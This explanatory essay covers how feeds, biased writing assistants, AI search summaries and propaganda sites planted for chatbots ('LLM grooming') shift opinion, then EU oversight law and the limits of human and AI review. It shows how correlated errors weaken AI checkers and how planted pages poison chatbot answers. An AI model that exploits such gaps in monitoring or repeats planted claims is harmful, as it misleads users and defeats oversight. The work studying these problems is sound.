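*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on Elon Musk's social network. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed and an algorithmic feed, which added posts from other accounts and reordered everything. The researchers randomly assigned active American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The main sample is the 4,965 users who completed the final survey.

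Some participants also installed a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each feed. News organisations wrote 26.7 per cent of the posts in the chronological feeds but only 11.3 per cent in the algorithmic ones. Political activists had a larger share in the algorithmic feeds, at 27.3 per cent compared with 21.5 per cent. The share of conservative posts was also higher there, at 17.1 per cent compared with 14.6 per cent, while the share of liberal posts was only one percentage point higher.

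People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became somewhat more conservative on current issues than those who stayed on the chronological feed. They were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. An index of all the questions on policy and current news moved by 0.12 standard deviations. If opinions follow a bell curve, that would move someone from the middle to about the 55th percentile. Party loyalty and hostility to the other party did not measurably change.

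Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. People who had followed conservative activists because of the algorithm kept following them, so their chronological feeds still contained the activists' posts. Gauthier and colleagues think this helps explain why a large study of Facebook and Instagram in 2020 found no political effect from turning the algorithms off. However, only 24 per cent of their participants had been using the chronological feed beforehand, and people who choose that feed may react differently from everyone else.

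The experiment does not show that anyone at X intended the result. It took place after Musk bought the company but about a year before he endorsed Trump, and earlier research found that the feed favoured right-wing posts under the previous owners too. Posts in the algorithmic feeds had nearly five times as many likes on average, so a formula that rewards popularity might favour some political material even if nobody intended it, and an owner who likes the outcome can leave the formula unchanged.

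Researchers have also deliberately changed how a feed is ranked. For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), an early version of a study that *Science* published in 2025, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues recruited 1,256 X users during the American election campaign. A browser extension sent each participant's feed to a language model, which identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. After three days without changes, the extension moved such posts down for some participants and added more of them for others over the next seven days, while control groups kept their normal feeds.

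Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.15 to 4.06. Those who saw more were 2.48 degrees colder. A press release on EurekAlert! compares these effects to about three years of change in American attitudes. That comparison makes two degrees sound large, but it doesn't show whether the change lasted, and the true effect of removing the posts could be close to zero.

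About three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, and the researchers found no significant change in how long people spent there or how often they shared posts. If these results hold more generally, a platform's owner could make a similar change without losing much traffic or alerting many users.

### An assistant with an opinion

The owner of a language model can slant it with a sentence of instructions. Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested the effect of a slanted assistant in two experiments with 2,582 people, published as *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*. Dolan (2026) describes the experiments in detail in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

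In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised tests in schools. Some wrote alone. Others received suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which they could accept by pressing a key. The researchers had set the model to favour the tests. Another group read a list of the model's arguments before writing without help.

People who used the AI writing assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position, on a five-point scale, than those who wrote alone. The suggestions had more effect than the list of arguments, and opinions moved even among the roughly 30 per cent who accepted none of the suggested words. Most people thought the assistant was reasonable and balanced. AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023) reports that an earlier version of this research found the same lack of awareness.

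The second experiment tested warnings. The researchers asked 1,097 people for their opinions and some weeks later had them write about the death penalty, votes for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Telling some of them before they wrote that the assistant was biased did not reduce the shift in their opinions, and neither did telling others immediately afterwards.

Warnings worked better in a medical task. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified tissue samples with advice from a system that made consistent mistakes, then classified more samples without advice. The warning reduced how much of the system's bias they picked up. Someone who doubts advice about a tissue sample can look at the sample again, whereas an essay question about the death penalty has no correct answer to check. Warnings may therefore help most when people can check the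 system's output against something else.

AI summaries in search results can change readers' opinions. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock pages of search results on disputed health topics. Compared with pages that had no summary, summaries that stressed benefits or harms moved attitudes in the expected direction by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Summaries at the top of the page moved attitudes more than those in the middle, but position did not significantly affect support for policies or what people said they would do.

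Both studies measured opinions soon after people saw the slanted text, so neither shows how long the change lasts. They also tested deliberate slants, so they show what an owner could do but aren't evidence that any company has done it. An outsider could detect a slant by repeatedly putting the same questions to a model with the political sides swapped. But the owner can change the instructions the next day, or give different instructions for different users.

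### Material planted for machines

Outsiders can influence an AI system's answers without any access to it by publishing pages that it will find. The best-known suspected case is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that promote the Russian government's views. The sites copy Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers rather than producing original articles, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). Copying takes little effort, and the network doesn't need many human readers if chatbots pass its content on to their users. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, the researchers who coined the term "LLM grooming" for this tactic present their evidence that the network was using it.

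NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested whether ten leading chatbots would repeat false claims from the Moscow-based Pravda network. They did so 33 per cent of the time, according to Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*. The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* reports that the chatbots correctly identified the claims as disinformation in 48.2 per cent of answers, and that 18.2 per cent were inconclusive. The audit used 15 false stories and did not publish results for each chatbot, according to Techdirt's *Automated 'Pravda' Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives Surreptitiously*.

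Seven weeks later, a second team got a much lower figure. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Britain and Switzerland, four times in each place. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5 per cent) supported a false claim. Links to the network's sites appeared in 34 answers, four of which used them to support disinformation.

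The choice of questions explains much of the gap. Five of the 13 came from NewsGuard, another five closely matched obscure stories on Pravda sites, and three concerned broad claims that reputable outlets had widely debunked. Of the 34 answers with Pravda links, 14 were responses to NewsGuard's questions, 20 to the obscure ones, and none to the broad ones. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that chatbots fall back on these sites when they find little else on a subject, a shortage the researchers call a "data void".

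Suppose a chatbot repeats a false claim in 30 per cent of its answers when only propaganda sites have covered the claim, and in 1 per cent when reputable outlets have debunked it. A test that uses only the first kind of claim will give a rate of 30 per cent, and one that uses equal numbers of both will give 15.5 per cent. People who ask about the weather and football will almost never see a false claim from those sites. All three results would be correct, and they differ because the chatbot was asked about different things.

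Questions like NewsGuard's reveal little about what most users see, but they may be a good guide to what happens when someone asks a chatbot whether a strange rumour is true, which is when an accurate answer matters most. NewsGuard also had a commercial reason to stress the danger, because it launched, alongside the audit, a service to protect AI models from such operations.

The timing could also have lowered the second figure. By then, chatbots could find reliable news coverage of NewsGuard's audit, and AI companies had had a chance to fix the answers it criticised. In November 2025, a writer for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) tried two of NewsGuard's questions on ChatGPT and Copilot. Both chatbots called the claims false and linked to fact-checkers, though the writer described the test as anecdotal.

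Data voids and deliberate planting are compatible explanations, because a propagandist can look for a void and fill it. Lawfare describes both accidental and deliberate cases, and Alyukov and colleagues accept that people may create voids on purpose. Their results do count against the idea that the sheer volume of planted material has made chatbots repeat Russian claims on subjects that good sources cover well.

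Readers can sometimes notice planted material by checking the links under an answer, but this is harder if the claim has first passed through a respectable site. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found the network cited on Wikipedia, which AI companies use heavily in training. A model trained on a claim may repeat it without a link.

### Filling the channel

Flooding people with information works even if nobody believes the messages. Alyukov and colleagues mention Operation Overload, a Kremlin-linked campaign that sent analysts large numbers of requests to debunk false stories. Analysts who worked on these requests had less time for other work.

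Suppose an attacker uses a language model to send the office 90,000 fake reports a day, on top of the 10,000 genuine ones. The ten readers could no longer skim them all, so they would depend on the filter. If 1 per cent of the fakes score highly enough to reach the readers, those fakes would fill 900 of the 1,200 places and take up three-quarters of the readers' day, leaving 300 places for genuine reports.

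Anybody who can send messages to a channel can try this. They mainly need to generate the text and obtain enough accounts or addresses to avoid a simple block. The office would notice 90,000 extra reports, but it might not find out who sent them or which genuine reports they had displaced.

The office's defences against the attack also change who gets heard. If it accepts reports only from senders it already knows, it will miss a report from an engineer who has never written before. If it buys a better filter, the seller gains influence over what the office knows, even if the seller had nothing to do with the attack.

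### Real people, machine-written messages

Before chatbots were in wide use, Matt Chessen, an American diplomat, forecast that AI would make propagandists much more effective. He called the tools "machine-driven communications", or MADCOMs, and described three possible futures: constant information conflict, attackers and defenders gaining the advantage in turn, and "cognitive security states", a phrase that suggests governments guarding what reaches their citizens' minds. Software can now write persuasive messages in bulk, as he expected, but his three futures remain predictions about how societies would respond.

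*Puppets or partners?* (Kunst, Bierwiaczonek et al., 2026) describes "cyborg propaganda", a version in which the accounts belong to real people. A campaign sends an app an instruction such as "oppose the tax bill", and a language model turns it into thousands of different posts, each adapted to the background and writing style of one supporter. The supporters approve the posts and publish them under their own names. Software then measures which posts did well and adjusts the next instruction.

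Campaigners once had to choose between paying people to write original posts and sending out identical ones that platforms could easily detect. A language model removes most of the writing cost, so recruiting people becomes the main expense. Kunst and colleagues say this gives organisers a reason to collect data about supporters' friends and neighbours. Readers would struggle to spot such a campaign from the posts, but the organiser still leaves traces, such as payments and an app that thousands of people have to download.

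Some of this has already happened. Act.IL, an app active until 2022, organised volunteers to spread political messages. LogiVote writes a different comment for each user to post, and journalists have confirmed clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal. Leaked documents from the Chinese firm GoLaxy describe a system that builds psychological profiles of political targets and generates content for them, with campaigns aimed at Hong Kong and Taiwan. Kunst and colleagues combine features of several products, some of which they know only from marketing material, so they do not show that any one campaign has run the whole cycle. They also predict that such campaigns will leave governments unable to tell what the public wants and slant the training data of later models. They accept that researchers dispute how well influence operations work.

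Supporters must approve each post before it appears, but their approval is weak evidence that the post reflects what they think. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (2026), Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues had 2,939 people write paragraphs of political opinion with and without AI help, then showed the paragraphs to 11,091 readers. Among other distortions, the AI made the writers seem more opinionated. The writers objected to many of the distortions but still preferred the AI's version after learning about them.

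Supporters might reasonably see such an app as a trade union. People who can't write well, or whose posts nobody reads, could use it to compete with professional lobbyists. Kunst and colleagues say this argument holds only if poor groups can afford the tools, supporters can see who is behind each instruction, supporters can make real changes to the text, and the organiser has to identify itself. They argue that the commercial products meet none of these conditions.

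### Small effects and other filters

The measured effects do not suggest that a feed's owner can make people believe whatever it likes. Seven weeks of X's algorithm did not, on average, change which party people identified with. In the study that reordered feeds, people who saw fewer hostile posts felt less angry and sad while scrolling, but a survey after the experiment found no such difference. Xu and colleagues found that summaries stressing benefits had more influence on people who knew little about the subject, so prior knowledge may offer some protection.

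Competition between chatbots also helps. Nearly all the Pravda links that Alyukov and colleagues found came from Copilot, so a user who asked a second chatbot would probably have seen different sources. But people have to suspect a problem before they ask again, and most users of the slanted writing assistant thought it was balanced. Competition may also reward some distortions. When Röttger and colleagues adjusted a model to distort writers' views less, people became less willing to accept its text.

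Users can also choose another filter. The extension that reordered X's feeds worked without the company's help, so an independent firm could offer such a filter. However, participants had to use X in a desktop browser, and most people would have no easy way to check what the new filter hid. EU rules require the largest platforms to offer a recommender system that does not rely on profiling, but this has little effect if few people select it. Most people in the X experiment had been using the default algorithmic feed. Even people who switch may keep the opinions and followed accounts they acquired before.

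### What a whole public can notice

These experiments measure how much a filter changes people's opinions on subjects they have already heard of. A filter can also determine which subjects they hear about.

Imagine that 40 people in a city fall ill after drinking tap water, and each posts about it. To persuade residents that the water is safe, the water company would have to overcome what the sick people know from experience. But if a feed ranks all 40 posts too low for anyone to see, the company doesn't have to persuade anyone, because each sick person assumes their illness was a one-off and no one asks the company about the water.

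An experiment that randomly assigns individuals to feeds could easily miss this. If the posts reached nobody in either group, both groups would give the same answers about the water, and the researchers would report no effect. The closest evidence in the X study is that the algorithmic feed had a smaller share of posts from news organisations. That alone does not prove users knew less, because activists and entertainers also post about the news.

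Such control requires a near-monopoly on attention. One local newspaper, or one doctor who sees six of the patients, could make the illness public. Competing systems therefore protect people better against hidden stories than against persuasion, since one independent source can reveal a story to everyone, while a slanted argument has to be answered for each person who believed it. The protection weakens if the newspaper finds its stories through the same feed, or if rival chatbots all search the same small set of pages.

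Outsiders could look for hidden subjects by reading a random sample of the posts that a platform showed to almost nobody, just as the office checks the reports its filter rejects. But they generally can't draw that sample without help from the platform's owner, who has the full list of those posts.

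## What can keep people in control of material they cannot read in full?

Platforms rarely give outsiders that kind of help unless a law requires it. Laws can also give rights to the staff who work with a filter and to the people it ranks. The European Union has several such laws.

### A duty to oversee

The EU's AI Act puts many of its duties on companies that make or use "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or scores borrowers. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the Act's rules on human oversight as they have stood since July 2026. Suppliers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it runs. The overseers must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. If a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other bodily features, at least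 two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive the two-person rule for police and border control.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. An amending regulation that took effect six days earlier postponed them, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for systems in sensitive fields such as hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. Article 14 therefore does not protect someone whose job application goes through screening software in 2026.

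Article 14 also mentions automation bias, and seems to be the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, according to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025). But it requires only that overseers can "remain aware" of a possible tendency to rely too much on the system. A supplier might try to comply with an on-screen warning, but in the experiment with slanted writing assistants, warning people about the assistant's slant did not reduce its effect on their opinions.

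Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the duty to make overseers aware of automation bias falls on the supplier, although many causes of that bias lie with the organisation that uses the system. A supplier can't change an employer's rule that each recruiter must process 400 applications a day. The employer has a separate duty to choose competent overseers. Enforcement will also be hard. To prove that a recruiter wrongly followed the software, somebody would have to know the right decision, and nobody knows how well a rejected applicant would have done the job.

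A regulator could get round this problem by planting cases whose answers it knows. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist can establish that a stop button exists and that staff have attended a course. An experiment could mix 50 faulty recommendations into a recruiter's normal work over several weeks and count how many she rejects. An employer could rely on a recruiter who rejects 40 of them, but not on one who rejects five, even if it meets every requirement on the checklist.

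### When a score counts as a decision

An older law, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), protects people affected by automated decisions. Article 22 of this privacy law gives them the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company can still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the company relies on a contract or on consent, the person can contest the decision and demand that a human intervene.

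The word "solely" seems to let companies avoid the rule by having an employee approve each decision. The EU's highest court, the CJEU, limited this option in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after the German credit agency SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her, it disclosed her score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said its clients made the actual decisions.

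The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the applicant's score was too low. The CJEU held that if a lender "draws strongly" on a score in this way, producing the score is itself a decision under Article 22. Under a narrower reading, SCHUFA could have withheld its reasons from OQ because it had made no decision, and the bank generally would not have had them to give.

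Credit scores remain lawful under the ruling if one of the exceptions applies, although the German court seriously doubted that German law provided a valid one.

The same reasoning may apply to filters. Suppose software ranks 400 job applications and a manager reads the top 20. She makes a real choice among those 20, but the other 380 applicants lose their chance without anyone reading their applications. A low rank affects them much as a low score affected OQ, though a court would have to decide whether the cases are similar enough. Article 22 would not help the office with 10,000 reports, because its filter ranks reports about machines rather than people.

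In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR. The digital rights group EDRi (2026) objected that the changes would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* later reported that a draft compromise among the member states had dropped the change to Article 22. According to White & Case, the GDPR changes were still under negotiation when the delay to the AI Act took effect.

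The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that does not rely on profiling. It also requires online platforms to explain the main criteria they use to recommend material and any options users have to change those criteria. Users can therefore find out what kinds of factors affect the ranking, but not which posts they missed because of it.

### Oversight as an excuse

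Ben Green, an expert on algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, argues that requiring people to oversee software can do harm. His paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) surveyed 41 policies and found that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight required. It also found that, because the policies assume people can, governments use human oversight to justify faulty systems, while agencies and their suppliers avoid responsibility for the harm.

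Suppose a council wants software that flags families for investigation, and critics object that a third of its flags are wrong. The council replies that a social worker will check each flag. If she has two minutes per family, the council may win the argument, but her checks may not catch many of the errors.

Green would keep human oversight, but he would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then have a say before the agency could adopt the system.

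There are also good reasons to keep the duties. Without them, a supplier could sell a system that nobody can stop, and an employee who noticed an obvious mistake might have no authority to correct it. A duty also gives a regulator grounds to ask who reviewed a case and how long the review took. Green's argument applies to using an overseer to excuse a bad system, and much less to adding one to a system that has already passed independent tests.

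### Telling an overseer from a rubber stamp

In *Liable, but Not in Control?*, Wagner (2019) uses the term "quasi-automation" for a system that is automatic except for a person who rubber-stamps its results, and he gives seven criteria for recognising one. In one of his cases, software analyses airline booking records and social media data to suggest which passengers police officers should search at the border. The table applies the criteria to those officers.

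| Criterion | Sign of a rubber stamp | Border officers |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Very little for each case | A border guard has 12 seconds on average to judge a traveller |
| Qualification | Little training for the task | Trained police, but perhaps not in how the software works |
| Liability | The person takes the blame if the system fails | Officers are personally liable, while the software's developers are not |
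| Support | Little help with demanding work | Unknown |
| Adaptation | The person has to fit in with the system | Officers carry out searches partly to test the software, though some can adjust it afterwards |
| Information | The person can't see everything relevant | The software gives a probability, and it is unclear what else officers see |
| Agency | The person very rarely disagrees | Officers can ignore a suggestion in theory but are very unlikely to |

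On this evidence, the officers do little more than approve the software's choices when they decide whom to search. They have more control later, because those who can adjust the software can reduce its false alarms, but this doesn't help passengers they have already searched.

The evidence is thin, though. The 12-second figure comes from the EU's border agency and is for ordinary checks on travellers, not decisions about the software's suggestions. Wagner bases his claim that officers follow the suggestions on conversations with people who know the field.

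His last criterion can also mislead, because even a careful overseer would rarely disagree with the output of very good software. Planting known errors in that output would help to distinguish careful overseers from those who approve everything without checking.

Wagner wants the rules for full automation to cover quasi-automation too, so that companies gain no legal advantage from adding a token human reviewer. Companies could avoid the stricter rules by giving their staff enough time, training and information. The CJEU reached a similar result for credit scores by treating the score itself as the decision, so it did not need to measure how carefully bank employees reviewed the scores.

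### Links to the sources

Overseers with enough time and authority still need a way to check the software's output. One simple aid is a link from each claim in a summary to the passage that supports it.

*AI Watchdog* (2026) reviews research showing that explaining a system's advice can make people more likely to accept it even when it is wrong. Across five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the advice took less effort than solving the problem without it. The studies did not test links to sources, but the same condition probably applies to them. A link to the exact sentence makes checking quicker than a link to a 40-page document, which may leave the reader with as much work as before.

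Suppose the head's daily briefing has 20 points, each linked to a report that takes three minutes to read. Reading every report would take an hour. Reading three at random takes nine minutes, and if four of the 20 points are wrong, she has about an even chance of finding at least one. After five such mornings, the chance is about 97 per cent. She won't correct most of the errors this way, but she will soon learn how far to trust the briefing. She has to choose the reports at random, though, and not just check the claims that surprise her.

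Breaking a task into visible parts may also make it easier to check. *AI Watchdog* cites a study of data analysis in which people were better at checking and steering an AI system's work when they could see and edit its goals and assumptions. The office's software could show the head its list of candidate points before it writes the briefing, so that she can restore the point about the cracked valve that it was about to leave out.

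### Judging first

A reviewer can also write down her own answer before she sees the machine's. Researchers call this a "cognitive forcing" method, because it interrupts people who would otherwise accept the machine's answer automatically. According to *AI Watchdog*, such methods reduce automation bias in single decisions more reliably than explanations do. But three of them failed to reduce bias in a study where 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. The failure was clearest among participants who didn't much enjoy hard thinking.

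People may also resist these methods. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier research in which the designs that most reduced reliance were often those people found frustrating, complex or cumbersome. An office that adopts such a design may have to stop its staff from working around it.

Judging a case before seeing the AI's advice takes extra time. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a paper on emergency medicine, describes an experiment in which people worked under time pressure. Those who saw the AI's advice before making a decision were faster than those who saw it afterwards, and about as accurate. *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging* reports that, in several studies, radiologists read chest scans faster when they could see the software's marks from the start than when they read the scan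 first. They performed only minimally worse with the marks visible from the start, although many of the studies compared a single task.

So judging first may be a poor use of time when seconds matter and the software is good. It makes more sense when a wrong approval could do serious harm and the decision can wait a few minutes.

A screen can also show the software's verdict before a person examines the material. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes radiologists who could see in their list of work, before opening any images, which examinations the software had classified as normal. A separate tab listed only those examinations, for faster reading. Some radiologists read that batch in the AI software and then switched to another program for the rest, partly because their colleagues' notes did not display properly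 across programs.

Suppose a reader in the office needs three minutes to read a report and decide what to do, and another 30 seconds to compare her decision with the software's recommendation. If the ten readers did this for every report, they would get through about 1,030 a day instead of 1,200. If the office hid the recommendation on only one report in ten, the comparisons would take the whole team a total of one hour a day. The office would still learn how often readers and software disagree when neither has seen the other's answer.

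### Practice, time and a different filter

Hiding those recommendations would also give each reader 12 unaided decisions a day, the kind of practice that Bainbridge recommended. The fractions experiment gives some reason to expect a benefit, but it didn't test whether regular practice maintains skills. A better test would give half the readers unaided work every day for six months, then switch off the software for everyone and compare how the two groups do.

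Limiting the volume of material gives reviewers more time for each item. In Shaw and Nave's study, people using a chatbot did somewhat better without a time limit, but they still got most puzzles wrong when the chatbot was wrong. An office that gives reviewers more time should therefore not expect them to catch most errors.

Suppose the office receives 12,000 recommendations a day and sets a minimum of 90 seconds for each review. Ten readers can then review 2,400. The other 9,600 have to wait, take effect without review, or go to 40 extra readers. The same ten readers could look at all 12,000 if they spent only 18 seconds on each, but with the minimum, the head would know which recommendations nobody had checked. She could also make sure that the 2,400 include every recommendation about a machine that could hurt someone.

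An office can also limit how much senders submit, though arXiv's cap of two papers a month had no visible effect on submissions in the cap's first three weeks.

Switching filters can change what people see, but the X experiment suggests it may not undo the old filter's influence. The researchers assigned the feeds, so people who choose their own may react differently.

The option to sort by time, which suits some social media users, would be useless to the office because the first reports to arrive are no more likely to matter than the rest. The head would do better to let readers switch between two filters that rank reports differently, as long as the filters don't miss the same reports.

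### A second machine as checker

The same condition applies when an office uses a second AI system to check the first. If each system misses 10 per cent of errors, 1 per cent of errors get past both if their misses are independent, and 10 per cent if they miss the same errors.

Most pairs will be somewhere in between. If *p* is the share of errors that each system misses, and *r* is the correlation between their misses, then:

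share that both miss = *p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

The correlation is 0 when the two systems' misses are unrelated and 1 when they are identical. If *p*, the share of errors each system misses, is 10 per cent, about 3 per cent of errors get past both systems at a correlation of 0.21, and about 6 per cent at 0.56.

Language models share many of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers that 71 models gave to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time on average. If they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers, they would have agreed a third of the time.

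Models from the same company tended to share more errors, but accurate models from different companies also shared many. One model from Google and one from the firm Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. A customer who bought both for a second opinion would have had almost no warning when both were wrong.

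*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve. The difficulty of the questions explained little of this. If the trend continues, better checkers will miss fewer errors, but adding a second checker will help less than its accuracy suggests, because the two will tend to miss the same errors.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested more recent models. They had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better answer in each of 400 pairs, and compared the choices with trusted labels. Each model was right between 91 and 93 per cent of the time. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. A majority vote among the three was right 93.3 per cent of the time, little better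 than one of them alone.

Buying from several companies barely helped. The average correlation between models' errors was 0.42 for leading models from different providers and 0.40 for three of Google's. Ten judges based on five smaller models shared fewer errors, with an average correlation of 0.21. By a standard formula, 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21), those ten still provided only as much evidence as about 3.5 independent judges. A manager who treats agreement among all ten as ten separate opinions will be far too confident.

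Some of these shared errors may not be errors. If a trusted label is wrong, every accurate model will seem to make the same mistake. Hossain and colleagues tested this on the ten smaller judges by randomly reversing up to 10 per cent of the labels, and the correlation hardly changed. But the leading models make so few errors that a handful of bad labels would affect their results more.

Using a different type of AI judge may not solve the problem either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared two "decision models" with language models and found that errors were also correlated between the two types. But two decision models are too few to represent the whole class, and disagreement among the human raters may explain part of the correlation.

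Pairing a leading model with a smaller one gives more independence than pairing two leading models, but it creates more work. In Hossain and colleagues' data, the correlation between leading and smaller models was only 0.07, but the smaller models were right 66 per cent of the time. Suppose a leading model with 92 per cent accuracy makes 1,000 choices between two answers and gets 80 wrong. A second leading model would disagree with it about 64 times, and a person who investigated every disagreement would find about 32 of the 80 errors. A smaller model would disagree about 350 times and reveal about 44 errors, so the person would have to investigate more than 280 additional cases to find about 12 more errors.

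Shared errors also affect people who apply to several organisations hoping that one will see their merits. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, almost everyone would get at least one interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about a fifth of applicants got none. Some of them may have been unsuitable, so the figure doesn't show how many the models rejected unfairly.

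Giving the second system different material may help more than choosing a different model. A checker that sees only the briefing and the passages it cites can't discover a report that the first system missed. The office could instead have the checker search all 10,000 reports for anything that contradicts the briefing. It could also add a crude rule, such as flagging every report that mentions a cracked valve. People still have to read some of the cases where both systems agree, because both may have missed the same error.

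### Matching the measure to the failure

If the filter keeps missing important reports, the office should have people read a random sample of the reports it rejects. Links and a more careful review of the 1,200 selected reports won't help, because neither covers the reports the filter rejected. A second filter may find some of the missing reports, but people would still have to sample the reports that both filters reject.

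If the briefing distorts reports that the filter did find, links to the exact passages are a better remedy. The head can open a few at random each morning. For an important decision, such as whether to close a factory, someone should read the main reports and write down a view before opening the summary.

Tired reviewers need a lighter caseload more than a warning about automation bias. The office can plant a few known errors among the recommendations, block them from taking effect, and measure how many each reviewer catches at different times of day. If a reviewer catches nine out of ten in the morning but only four in the late afternoon, she should get the cases about dangerous machines before lunch.

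When software acts too fast for anyone to intervene in time, people have to set limits before it starts. Suppose a fault makes the software stop ten machines a minute, and someone needs five minutes to notice and shut it off. By then, 50 machines are idle. If the software could stop only one machine a minute without approval, only five would be idle. But the same limit would be dangerous on a day when 50 machines really were overheating, so operators should let the software quickly stop machines that are easy to restart and keep the strict limit for those that take days.

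## Does this dependence reduce human agency?

Operators who set limits in advance still decide what the software may do, even if they can't follow what it is doing. Whether they have lost agency depends on whether one looks at their ability to understand, to choose or to change the outcome. The ability to change the outcome includes being able to take a task back from the software.

Having options, understanding a system and being able to stop using it are separate parts of human agency, and one can increase while another decreases. A driver with a navigation app can reach any address in an unfamiliar city, so she has more places to choose from, but she may never learn how the streets connect. She is free to switch the app off, but she would then be lost. If a credit agency published every factor in its scores, rejected borrowers would understand their situation better, but they would have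 no more choice if every bank used the same scores. An office that kept enough trained readers could stop using its automated filter immediately, even if nobody there knew how the filter worked.

For the 2023 report *The Future of Human Agency*, Pew Research Center and Elon University asked 540 technologists, academics, business people and activists whether the designers of AI systems would, by 2035, let people easily control most of the technology-aided decisions relevant to their lives. Fifty-six per cent said no and 44 per cent said yes.

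Pew Research Center's *About this canvassing of experts* explains that the organisers emailed more than 10,000 people in the summer of 2022, encouraged them to share the link, and counted whoever chose to answer. The respondents were therefore not a scientific sample. Pew describes the 44 per cent as people who "hope or expect" that designers will leave humans in control, so some may have been stating a hope rather than a prediction. The respondents answered a few months before ChatGPT was released.

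The respondents' reasons are more useful than the count because they show that people were thinking of different parts of agency. In an essay published by Pew Research Center, the industrial engineer Barrett Caldwell expects designers to offer people control, but he expects most people not to use it unless it is easy and cheap. In Pew Research Center's *Expert essays on human agency and digital life*, the futurist Jamais Cascio describes people who have full control over which option they pick, but only from a list the system has narrowed. He thinks they lose little if they can still do something that isn't on the list, and a great deal if they can't or don't know that they can.

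In Pew Research Center's *Closing thoughts on human agency* (2023), Peter Levine, who studies citizenship at Tufts University, expects AI to help people choose among products because that is good for sales. But he suspects that fewer people will be able to shape their lives around their own principles if corporations and governments control most of the AI. He also discusses collective agency, which requires groups to deliberate before they act together. This is harder when nobody can see how a decision was made.

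### Decisions that citizens cannot follow

Danaher's "threat of algocracy" concerns public decisions, which people have to obey whether or not they like the system that produced them. An algocracy, as Danaher uses the word, is a system in which algorithms collect and organise the information for decisions, and so shape what people can do within it. He doesn't mean that machines seize power, and he doesn't intend the word as an insult. His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

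- Legitimate public decision-making must allow people to participate in it and comprehend it.
- Growing reliance on algorithms limits both participation and comprehension.
- That reliance therefore threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

He adapts it from the philosopher David Estlund's argument about "epistocracy", or rule by those who know best. Even if experts make better decisions, Estlund objects to giving them power over people who can't understand their reasons.

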